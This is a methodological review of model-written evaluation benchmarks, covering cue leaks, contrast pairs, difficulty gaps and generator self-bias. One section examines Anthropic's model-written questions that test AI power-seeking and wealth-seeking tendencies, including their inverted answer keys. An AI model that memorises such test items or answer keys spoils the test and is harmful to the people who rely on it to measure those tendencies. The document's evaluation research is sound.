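Namjoo and colleagues cleaned TruthfulQA by repeatedly removing the pair that most reinforced the cues and refitting their statistical model. Once the model's accuracy was close to chance, they put back any pairs that didn't make the leak worse. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the model's accuracy is 52.2%. That figure is not independent evidence that the set is clean, because the researchers chose the pairs to make these six features useless.

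The smaller set ranks 14 language models in roughly the same order as the full one, though a typical random subset of the same size matches the full set's order slightly more closely. It also covers topics less evenly. Only 1 of 10 politics questions and 6 of 22 about superstitions were kept, compared with 78 of 100 in the category "misconceptions".

The researchers also tested whether training on the leaky version harms classifiers. They had Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, write answers to 131 questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answers were longer and opened with negations. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the full TruthfulQA chose the true answer in only 26.7% of pairs. Accuracy this far below 50% means it had learned the cues. When trained on the cleaned set instead, it scored 45.0%, and four of the eight other classifiers also improved significantly.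 Some of the reversed answers are oddly worded, which could lower every score, but both versions of each classifier were tested on the same answers.

Asking the generator to avoid cues isn't enough. For another 131 questions, Namjoo and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to write naturally and not to think about features such as negation and length. Their six-feature classifier still chose the true answer in 59.5% of pairs when trained on TruthfulQA, and in 67.9% when trained on the cleaned set. The standard error is about 4 points, so the second result is very unlikely to be chance. These cues are much weaker than those in the rewritten versions of SNLI. That doesn't show that newer generators leave weaker cues, because the tasks differ and the classifier was not trained on the new answers.

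Removing the questions that one method can guess can also leave a test set that another method can guess. GoldenSwag, a subset of the older benchmark HellaSwag, was meant to be harder to answer without the question. It was harder for models that were simply given the options, but the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

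The format of the questions can prevent some leaks. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) compares LEXam, which doesn't leak, with a set of legal exam questions that does. In LEXam's 1,655 four-option questions, the legal statements are part of the question and the options only refer to them by number, as in "ii and iii", so someone who sees only the options has no statements to judge. Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the options. The tested model then answers in its own words, and another model checks whether the answer matches the correct one.

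### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two nearly identical items with different right answers. For the company's filter, one message could be "I know where you live, so I'll drop the parcel off tonight" and the other "I know where you live, so watch your back tonight". The features the two messages share, including the topic and the opening, occur once in each class, so they can't predict the label.

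Even when the counts are equal, the part that differs between the two messages in a pair can reveal the label. If the generator ends every threat with "watch your back", the filter only has to recognise that phrase. Whether a message was written by a model can also reveal the label. If the company always takes a real threat and has a model rewrite it as a harmless message, the model-written message in each pair is always the harmless one. Starting half of the pairs from a real harmless message and having the model rewrite it as a threat avoids this.

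Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, dealt with two kinds of skew that remain after pairing. Their benchmark tests whether models can judge cause and effect. Each pair consists of two yes-or-no questions about the same three events:

| Events | Does the first cause the second? | Does the third cause the other two? |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella sales, traffic jams, monsoon season | No | Yes |
| Typing practice, typing speed, city budget week | Yes | No |

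If all the pairs were like the first row, "yes" and "no" would be equally common, but a model could answer every question from its form alone. Wang and colleagues therefore included an equal number of pairs with the answers reversed, as in the second row. Because models might also link a particular wording to an answer, half of the pairs are questions and half are statements that the model must accept or reject. All four combinations of answer pattern and phrasing have the same number of pairs.

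One item from each pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set. A model that copied the answer to the most similar training item would therefore get every test item wrong. The benchmark has three parts, each with a different causal structure and 1,000 test items. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on the answers alone and then on reasoning steps followed by the answers.

| Part | No training | Trained on answers | Trained on reasoning steps and answers |
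|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause (as in the first example) | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| Chain of causes | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Common effect | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% |

Training on answers raised accuracy by less than 3 points, which suggests that few easy cues carry over from the training items to the test items. This result isn't conclusive, because the training items with opposite answers lower accuracy and could hide a gain from such a cue.

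The two examples in the first table suggest a cue. City budget week is unrelated to typing, while the monsoon is related to both umbrella sales and traffic. If most pairs follow this pattern, a model could get the right answer from the form of the question and whether the third event is related to the other two, without working out what causes what.

A partial-input test can't detect this cue. The events alone don't predict the label, because each set of events has one "yes" and one "no", and the question's form alone doesn't predict it either. To find the cue, a builder would have to give a simple classifier both the question's form and a measure of how closely the events are related, such as how often they occur in the same texts.

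## Does a model-written test measure the same thing as a human-written one?

The items in a model-written test may be valid, meaning that they follow the test's rules and have the right answer recorded, but easier than human-written ones. An easier test may still rank models in the same order. A company choosing between two filters only needs the ranking to be right, while one that wants to know how many threats its filter will miss needs the difficulty to be right too. In the comparisons so far, most generated items were valid, and many generated sets were easier than the human-written ones. Model rankings on the two kinds of test matched well on some tasks and badly on others.

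### Two reading tests rewritten by GPT-4 Turbo

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared the two kinds of test most directly. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, write new versions of DROP and CondaQA, two human-written reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. DROP's questions require counting, comparing or calculating, while CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation.

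In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man named Parsons owned, except a guitar and a car. The question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire. In an edited version of the passage, only the car survives, so the answer changes from yes to no. Each CondaQA question comes with a bundle of four passages: the original and three edited versions. One edit rewords the negation, one changes what is negated, and one removes the negation. A model gets credit for a bundle only if it answers correctly for all four passages.

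The instructions for the original crowd workers made poor prompts, so the researchers split the work into steps. For CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo identified what the passage negates, considered what follows from that negation, and then wrote a question. It wrote eight questions per passage and checked them against the rules in further calls, and the researchers kept the first that passed. A list of nine kinds of reasoning, such as subtraction and counting, helped with DROP, but a similar list for CondaQA made far more questions invalid.

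One of the researchers then judged 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of about 100 DROP questions to be valid. In an earlier trial of the final DROP prompt, all 16 questions were valid. If the true rate is 88.7%, all 16 questions would be valid in about 15% of such trials (0.887¹⁶), so a trial that small is too small to rely on.

### What the raters preferred

Gill and colleagues also showed 16 researchers and doctoral students in language processing pairs of generated and human-written items, without saying which was which, and asked which item better followed the test's definition. Going by the published percentages, the raters preferred the generated question in 19 comparisons and the human-written one in 16, and had no preference in the other 28. For the edits, they preferred the generated version more often for all three CondaQA types, and the human version more often for DROP,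 where the edit adds a reasoning step to a question.

Across all comparisons, the preference between generated and human-written CondaQA questions is close to a tie. Among comparisons where both the rater and the researcher considered the generated question valid, the generated questions won 53% and lost 20%. The full count is fairer, because this filter removes bad generated questions but leaves in bad human-written ones.

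Skilled people wrote the original items, so it may seem surprising that the generated ones did even as well. Gill and colleagues think the generated items did well because they were simple and followed the definitions closely, while the human writers interpreted the definitions more freely. Raters considered 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58% of the human-written ones.

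*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in another field. Raters mistook 164 of 196 model-written student errors for human ones, and gave them a higher average plausibility score than real errors (4.27 against 3.78). But mistakes in conditions and boundary values made up 68% of the model's errors, while real students' mistakes varied more. The raters' scale gave higher scores to errors that showed one clear misconception, so the model's narrow range raised its score.

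Similar style doesn't show that two tests measure the same thing either. Babalola, Ojokoh and Boyinbode (2025), in *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset*, had Llama 3 write negative headlines and compared them with real ones for readability, meaning and grammar. The only marked difference was in the use of proper nouns, but a program that detects negative headlines could still score quite differently on the two sets.

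### Higher scores on the generated versions

Gill and colleagues compared the difficulty of the two versions by testing five models on both. They used only generated items that one of the researchers had judged valid and that at least two of three crowd workers had answered the same way. Collecting the workers' answers cost $1,744, far more than generating the questions. The DROP score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

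| Tested model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | CondaQA bundles, human | CondaQA bundles, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7% | 79.7% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8% | 84.1% | 37.2% | 47.7% |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4% | 83.1% | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0% | 81.4% | 51.2% | 36.4% |
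| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7% | 76.3% | 39.5% | 38.6% |

Every model scored higher on single questions in the generated version, by an average of 21 points on DROP and 7 on CondaQA. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, but other companies' models also scored higher, so self-bias can't fully explain the gap. The main exception was on bundles, where Llama 3.3 did much worse on the generated version of CondaQA.

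The large gap on DROP is weaker evidence than it looks because the human-written questions in this comparison were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them, 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, and 84.8 on the generated ones. The generated questions were therefore much easier than this human-written sample but perhaps no easier than DROP as a whole. Gill and colleagues checked whether the human sample was hard because a larger share of its questions had numerical answers, but they rejected this explanation because the generated set had an even larger share.

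CondaQA doesn't have this problem. On the full human-written development set, o3-mini scored 72.4% and Llama 3.3 78.8%, close to their results in the table. Both scored higher on the generated questions, o3-mini by about 11 points and Llama by about 3. The crowd workers' check may account for some of this difference, because it removed ambiguous questions from the generated set, and the human-written questions didn't go through the same check.

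The generated CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that generated questions may follow regular patterns or lack the creativity of human ones. They also suggest that splitting the task into steps may have made the questions more valid but easier.

Real users can also be harder to understand because their questions are vague. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared human-written and generated questions for systems that search a collection of documents before answering. In three of the four test sets, the generated questions tended to be more specific and technical, while the human ones were often general or vague. In the fourth, which uses the older reading test SQuAD, the human-written questions were also very specific. A system that handles precise questions well may still fail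 when a user doesn't know the right term.

### A changed order on one test but not the other

The five models finished in the same order on both versions of DROP, but not on CondaQA, where GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy on the human-written questions and the highest on the generated ones. Llama 3.3 also fell from first to last on CondaQA bundles.

A rank correlation measures this kind of agreement. It is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. For single questions, it is 1 on DROP and −0.3 on CondaQA.

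Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones even for comparing models. The DROP result doesn't support that, and the CondaQA result comes from very small sets. The CondaQA percentages correspond to 43 human-written and 44 generated bundles, so one bundle changes a score by more than 2 points. On the human-written version, four of the five models were within two bundles of each other, so their order there is mostly chance. Llama's fall from 22 bundles to 16 is larger, but still only about 1.4 standard errors. These results suggest that an order can change, but 44 bundles are far too few to tell how often it does.

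### Do newer generators write harder tests?

GPT-4 Turbo is now old, so its successors might write tests closer to human ones. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is the closest comparison with newer generators, although its task is library cataloguing. For this benchmark, 25 models wrote 62,899 documents to order in late 2025 and August 2026. The tested models must assign each document to one of 21 subjects from the Library of Congress classification.

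Bommarito compared these documents with two human-made collections: passages from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and LCSHBench, a set of university library records. He trained a simple word-frequency classifier on part of each collection and tested it on the rest. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 21 subjects, was 0.88 on the generated documents, 0.51 on the Gutenberg passages and 0.56 on the library records. Cutting every text to its first 200 words changed the scores only slightly, to 0.85, 0.45 and 0.55.

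One reason for the gap is that the generators tend to name the subject. The name of the subject class appears in the first 200 words of 19.1% of generated documents but only 6.1% of Gutenberg passages. Yet deleting every word that came from a document's labels, including its topics and genre, lowered the average score of 21 models by only 3.4 points on the generated documents and 1.2 on the Gutenberg passages, so most of the gap must have other causes.

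Some of the difference may come from the kind of text rather than from who wrote it. A classifier trained on Gutenberg passages scored only 0.21 on the library records, even though people had made both collections. Novels are very different from catalogue entries, and the generated documents differ from both. Gill and colleagues controlled for this better by using the same passages in both of their versions.

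The rankings agreed much better than the scores. Across 24 text-embedding models, the generated set's rank correlation on subject classification was 0.87 with Gutenberg and 0.77 with the library records. The two human-made collections had a higher correlation with each other, 0.96, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. On three other tasks with the same subjects, such as search, the generated set's correlations with the human-made collections ranged from 0.81 to 0.95.

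Weak models can make such agreement look better than it is, because they rank at the bottom on almost any test. When Bommarito removed three of them, all the correlations still met the standard he had set in advance, but the lowest fell from 0.77 to 0.66. All the models were also small, with fewer than 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The result is therefore weak evidence about rankings of the strongest current models, which are thousands of times more expensive to train and often score much closer together.

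Zheng and colleagues also checked the validity of model-written items in *BenchBench*, whose generators included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Automatic checks removed between 3.5% and 14.1% of the items, depending on the generator. Two people then read 146 items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the much higher share of invalid questions in the GPT-4 Turbo study, because a question can break a detailed guideline without being fatally flawed.

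The models that Zheng and colleagues tested answered between 81% and 86% of the remaining items correctly, depending on the generator. The paper has no matching scores for the human-written benchmarks that served as templates, so it can't show whether the new items are easier. The generated tests preserved the expected order of models much better in some subjects than in others. For some comparisons, that expected order may have come from a consensus of the generated tests rather than from human-written items.

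Tests written by newer models have received encouraging ratings. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that more capable models tend to write better and more complex tests for conversational agents, according to judge models whose scores agreed moderately with one person's ratings of 50 tasks. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two judge models gave maths and physics problems by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro higher average scores than problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard human-written test. But the judges rated only quality, and nobody measured how many of the problems models could solve. Raters in the GPT-4 Turbo study also liked generated questions that turned out to be easier, so high ratings don't show that newer models' questions are as hard as human-written ones.

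### Agreement depends on the task

An older comparison covers more kinds of task. In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) had six models write new versions of six human-made datasets, then tested the same models on samples of 200 real items and on the generated versions. The tasks were intent detection (working out what a user wants), text similarity (rating how close two sentences are in meaning) and entity recognition (finding and classifying names in a text).

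The table shows the typical difference in scores, calculated as the root mean square over the tested models, in hundredths of a point on the original scale from 0 to 1. All the figures use scores averaged over the six generators.

| Task and dataset | Typical difference in score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Intent detection, SNIPS (7 intents) | under 7 | 0.94 |
| Intent detection, ATIS (17 intents) | about 24 | 0.94 |
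| Text similarity, headlines | about 20 | 0.83 |
| Text similarity, tweets and news | about 17 | 0.83 |
| Entity recognition, literature | under 7 | 0.77 |
| Entity recognition, politics | about 14 | 0.71 |

With six models, a rank correlation of 0.94 means two adjacent models have swapped places, and 0.77 could mean the first and third have swapped. Agreement on entity recognition was therefore fairly good when models had to find the exact name. When they got credit for finding part of a name, the correlation fell to 0.60 for literature and 0.20 for politics.

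Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that generated data works well for simple tasks and less well for complex ones. The model rankings fit this conclusion, but the scores don't, because generated data matched the real scores better on entity recognition, the more complex task, than on ATIS, a set of questions about flights. A test can reproduce scores well and still rank the models wrongly if their scores are close together, since small errors can then change the order.

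The 24-point gap on ATIS may be partly due to a difference in the mix of labels. The paper doesn't report how often each of the 17 intents occurs in either version. But the prompts included one example of each intent, which could have led to a fairly even spread, while real customers probably ask for some things much more often than others.

Suppose a rare intent has 2 of the 200 real questions and 12 of 200 generated ones. A model finds all of them but also assigns 2% of the other questions to that intent. On the real set, it has 2 true positives and about 4 false positives, so its F1 for that intent is 0.50. On the generated set, it has 12 true positives and about 4 false positives, so its F1 is 0.86. The model has the same error rates on both sets, and averaging F1 over intents doesn't remove the gap between the two scores.

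Changing only the label mix would change precision but not recall (the true positive rate), apart from chance. Precision differed by about 28 points and recall by about 22. Unless the rarest intents had so few questions that their recall was mostly chance, the label mix could explain at most part of the gap, and the questions for each intent must also have differed.

### When unchecked labels scramble the ranking

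*MIMDE* (Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues, 2024) found both good and bad agreement between the human-written and model-written versions of its test. For the human version, more than 1,000 people answered five survey questions about British policy, such as whether to change the voting age. The tested models had to list the points people made, then mark which points each answer contained. For the generated version, several models wrote answers based on a given opinion and one to three points to include.

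The researchers tested 20 models on both versions. When the task was to list the points, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71, and models typically scored 10 to 20 points higher on the generated answers. When the task was to mark the points in each answer, the correlation was only 0.13, and 18 of the 20 models found a smaller share of the points in the generated answers than in the human ones.

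Three people had labelled each human answer, but the labels of the generated answers were the points in the prompt. Francis and colleagues suspect that the generators left some of these points out or expressed them unclearly. A model that correctly reported that a point was missing would then lose credit, so we can't conclude from the scores that the generated answers were harder to read.

Generated answers were also meant to contain more points (2.0 on average, compared with 1.3), so the labels may be only part of the explanation. It would still have been worth paying people to check the labels on at least a sample of the answers, since the generated version cost only £443, compared with £7,772 for the human one.

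### 24,500 questions about AI risk

Difficulty isn't the issue for tests that have no right answers. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions about the tendencies of AI systems, in 16 categories such as desire for power, desire for wealth and willingness to cooperate with other AIs. One question is whether the AI will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help. An AI counts as seeking power if it answers that it will and that it wants to start today. The score for each category is the share of answers that match the tendency.

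People wrote about a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest, some of which crowd workers checked. If both kinds of question measure the same tendency, a model should score about the same on both. A 2024 audit found that the scores differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

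The differences were statistically significant in at least 14 of the 16 categories. The auditors tested significance by running the models four times on the same questions, which accounts for randomness in the models' answers but not for randomness in which questions were written. With thousands of questions, the second kind of randomness is unlikely to matter for gaps as large as 63 points, but it could matter for the small ones.

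The audit also found that the answer keys for two entire categories, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, were inverted, so that the harmless answer counted as the harmful one. The auditors list this among the problems with the model-written questions, but they don't say whether they corrected the keys before calculating the gaps.

If the auditors did not correct the answer keys, the most striking result in the audit could come from an error in the key. Each model-written question has two options, so Haiku's 88% would become 12% with the right key. The gap would shrink from 63 points to 13 and reverse, and Haiku would seem less inclined to seek power on the model-written questions than on the human-written ones. If the auditors had already corrected the keys, the 63-point gap is real.

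The average gap depends less on this, because correcting one of 16 categories by 50 points lowers the average by about 3 points. Even if another inverted key caused the whole gap for wealth-seeking, Haiku's average would only fall from 23 points to about 16 at the lowest, so other causes must be involved.

The audit found that some questions appeared ten or more times, which gave them extra weight. Some items had answer options but no question, and others ran several questions together. A few options included hints, such as a note that the answer shows the system seeking influence, or an instruction to pick it. The auditors considered these hints rare and probably accidental, since the generator may have been repeating something from its training data.

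The format differed too. Human-written items had a consistent layout and ended with a prompt for the answer, while model-written items used varying headings and never ended with such a prompt. Some human-written questions had up to eight options. If only one of eight options matches the tendency being tested, a model that picks at random will choose it 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% when there are two options. Two sets can therefore give different scores even for a model with no tendency.

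### Writing the risk questions again

The original generator was an early version of Claude from 2022, so the auditors had newer models write the questions again. They kept Anthropic's description of each category and changed most of the rest of the procedure:

- They wrote ten examples per category, each with a short explanation of what the question tests, and put five of them in each prompt.
- They asked for 40 questions at a time, because a model that can see its earlier questions is less likely to repeat them.
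- They added a randomly chosen instruction about the framing, such as a historical setting or a moral dilemma.
- They required a fixed format, which also stated which answer matched the tendency.
- They had a different model rate each question from 1 to 10 and discarded those below 7.

With a newer generator, the gap between human-written and model-written questions shrank to 2 or 3 points, but only after the auditors extracted common topics from the human-written questions and told the generator to write about them. A better generator was therefore not enough on its own, and part of the original gap probably came from differences in topic.

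Some of the improvement may also have come from the new answer keys. If inverted keys had inflated the original gaps, any new set with correct keys would have reduced them, even if the questions were no better. The auditors changed the generator, the prompts, the topics and the keys together, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

Even with the topics, a simple classifier could still separate human-written from model-written questions about power-seeking with 70% accuracy in the new set, compared with 99% in the original. A model could therefore give similar answers to both kinds of question even though the texts still differed.

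The auditors left the topic instructions out of the final set because they didn't want to copy the human-written questions too closely. Those questions missed some relevant topics and had flaws of their own, and the judge model rated them lower on average than the original model-written ones (7.2 against 8.1). Leaving the instructions out is reasonable for a test that should cover more topics, but the gap of 2 or 3 points therefore applies to an intermediate version, not to the questions they released.

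## How do the generator's own biases enter the test?

A generator can bias a test in two ways. It may favour certain topics, groups or styles, so that its items cover only part of what the tested models will meet in use, which can shift every model's score. It may also write items that suit itself. Self-bias, the advantage a model has on a test it wrote or scored, distorts comparisons between models. Counting the items in each class does not reveal either bias.

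### Equal classes with too little variety

Surveys are useful for detecting bias in content because researchers know how real people answered. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared data about people generated by 15 language models with seven real surveys, on subjects such as marriage, health and attitudes. It checked the shares of each answer, the links between answers and the order of events in people's lives. When the models had little information about each person, they strongly tended to reduce the variety of real populations to a few simplified types. For example, if 60% of older people hold an opinion, a model might assign it to nearly all the older people it invents.

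*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which language models play the part of people. Most of those that checked for variation found less than in human populations. A generator asked for 250 harmful messages could easily produce the same few types, although test items differ from invented survey answers and a detailed prompt may reduce the problem.

Those types might leave out threats from former partners, for example, which often allude to a shared past and may be harder for the filter to catch. The measured true positive rate would then be too high even though the classes are equal in size, as with the 900 blunt insults in the earlier example. Writing more messages of the same types wouldn't correct it. The generator can also narrow the class further by refusing to write some messages.

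Quotas for each kind of message correct the generator's biases only for the kinds the builder has thought of. Using several generators might add other kinds, but the generators may share some biases. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied more than 70 models with 100 open-ended requests. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long identical passages.

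Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity is unremarkable. The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and any two answers to the same request will have more in common than those do. They still found some excess similarity under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse, so a test builder should vary the prompts as well as the generators.

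### Measuring self-bias

A model's high score on its own test doesn't prove self-bias, because the test may simply be easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, correct for this by dividing the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test.

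Suppose a model scores 66% on the human-written test, where the reference models average 60%, and 84% on its own test, where they average 70%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.20, so its self-bias is 0.10. Without that bias, it would have scored 77% on its own test (1.10 × 70%). Self-bias therefore accounts for 7 points of the 18-point gain, and the easier test accounts for the other 11.

The same ten researchers used the method from their earlier paper, *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, to generate tests with seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics, measured against MATH, a human-written set of competition problems, and 0.058 in language understanding, measured against MMLU-Pro. If the reference models average 70%, these values equal about 7 and 4 percentage points.

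The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline because some models may have trained on them. A statistical check found signs of this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Such training inflates a model's relative score on the human-written test, so its self-bias looks too small and the other models' self-bias looks too large. These errors should cancel out in the averages because the seven models were also the reference models. Their relative scores therefore average exactly 1 on any test, whatever they have memorised.

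### When the answer key repeats the generator's mistakes

Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes separately. They used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human writers and labellers where relying on people would have been impractical.

| Possible cause | Test used to isolate it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human-written questions with the model's own answers as labels | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
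| Question topics | The model's questions, reworded and labelled by o3-mini | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | Human-written questions reworded by the model, with human labels | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, a third more than the total self-bias of 0.103, so the parts must overlap. The experiment may also exaggerate the role of wrong labels, because the models labeled human-written questions, which they may well get wrong more often than questions they wrote themselves.

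Wrong labels help the generator because it tends to make the same mistake again when it takes the test. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and the generator and another model both score 80% on the rest. On the mislabelled items, the generator repeats its error 80% of the time, while the other model happens to give the same wrong answer 30% of the time:

generator: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 80% = 80%

other model: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%.

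The generator gains five points although the two models are equally good on the correctly labelled items. Correcting the labels could reverse their ranking. The generator would be right on at most 20% of the previously mislabelled items, for a total of at most 74%, while the other model could reach 79%.

A test with two classes has only one wrong answer per item, so every model that misjudges a mislabelled item gets credit for it. With four options, two wrong models could choose different answers, but they often choose the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong. In one collection, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, as did related ones. A wrong label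 can therefore also raise the scores of models related to the generator, and a second model that checks the labels may approve it.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models match their own labels at least as often, on average, as labels from a randomly chosen model in the group. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a particular question. If it labels the question and later answers it independently, the two answers match with probability Σ p_i(y)², summed over the possible answers. If model j provides the label instead, the probability is Σ p_i(y) p_j(y). With T models, the average advantage of self-labelling is

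(1 / 2T²) × Σ (p_i(y) − p_j(y))²,

summed over all pairs of models and all answers. Squares can't be negative, so the advantage is zero only if all the models have the same answer probabilities.

On average, models match their own labels more often than each other's, but this isn't true of every model. Suppose model A calls a message harmful 90% of the time and model B calls it harmful 60% of the time. A matches its own label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and B matches its own 52% of the time, an average of 67%. They match each other's labels 58% of the time. B does better on A's labels than on its own because A is more consistent.

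### Mixing several generators

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose uses several generators at each stage:

1. Every generator suggests topics and other attributes for the questions. Each then merges all the suggestions into one list and writes questions from it.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question, so that a set no longer has a single style.
3. All the generators answer each question. The one that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the final label.
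4. The final test takes more questions from some generators than from others. A generator's share depends on how closely the models' scores on its questions correlate with their scores on the whole mixture. Because new shares change the mixture, the calculation repeats until they settle.

The table shows the effect in mathematics. The last column is the correlation between the reference models' scores on the generated test and their scores on the human-written one. It would be 1 if the two sets of scores rose in perfect proportion.

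| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| One generator, improved labels only | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| One generator's questions after steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Equal shares from several generators | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Adjusted shares | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Across three tasks and two methods of writing questions, the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The full procedure used about 30% more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for).

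Most of the reduction came from mixing the questions. Improving the labels had a small effect on self-bias, but wrong labels could still be the main cause because most of them remained. The share of labels that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Mixing questions from several models reduces self-bias because each model writes only a fraction of the test. With equal shares, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven. Adjusting the shares made almost no difference with three generators (0.030), probably because three sets are too few to estimate the consensus well. The adjustment also relies on that consensus being right. If most of the generators have the same fault, a generator without it gets a smaller share. Writing more questions didn't reduce self-bias, which stayed at about 0.021 with equal shares as the number of questions per subtask rose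 from 50 to 200.

A mixture of questions from several generators can still be unfair to models that wrote none of them. Suppose five generators each write a fifth of the questions, and each has a 5-point advantage on the questions it wrote. The comparison among the five is fair, but each gains about one point over an equally good model outside the group.

### Three translators that each came first

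Self-bias can be stronger when the generator also scores the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, a study they revised in 2026, tested this on translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language. All three models translated every text, and the one that had written it rated the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the ratings for each text into ranks, where 1 is best:

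| Translator | Average rank in Gemini's test | In GPT-4.1's test | In Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first in its own test. Someone who used only Claude's test would have picked Claude as the translator, though it came last in the other two.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank in its own test minus its average rank in the other two. A negative value means that the model favours itself, and Claude's is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 = −0.55. Part of this gap may come from the other models' self-bias, because each of their tests favours its own maker and so pushes Claude down.

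To separate writing from scoring, the researchers had an independent program, MetricX-QE, score translations of the generated texts. They also had the three models score translations of human-written texts:

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Scored translations of human-written texts | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
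| Wrote the texts and scored the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

All three models showed significantly stronger self-bias when they both wrote the texts and did the scoring than when they only wrote the texts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The middle row complicates this conclusion, because for Gemini and GPT-4.1, scoring alone produced a larger bias than writing and scoring together. The two biases therefore don't simply add up, although Xu and colleagues warn that this row isn't directly comparable because the texts differ. Scoring seems to be the larger source of bias, and a builder can avoid it by using a different judge.

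### Why low-resource languages were worst hit

Bemba and Aymara are low-resource languages, meaning little training text is available in them. The self-bias was strong when the models wrote in these languages and translated into English, with values from −0.16 to −0.62. It ranged from −0.15 to +0.14 when they wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. The language of the generated text therefore affects self-bias more than the language pair does.

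Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a model with a limited command of a language falls back on a few patterns of its own, which it can translate more easily than its competitors can and may also recognise when it scores. The texts fit this description. Each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts, even across topics, and all three models used a less varied vocabulary than human writers. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, at least ten four-word sequences were repeats, and some texts repeated one word over and over.

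The evidence that these repetitions cause self-bias is weaker. When the three models translated Gemini's texts, Gemini left out the repetitions most often, but in Aymara the difference was only 2 texts out of 52. Repetition also can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's texts had no such repetitions and its combined self-bias was still the strongest.

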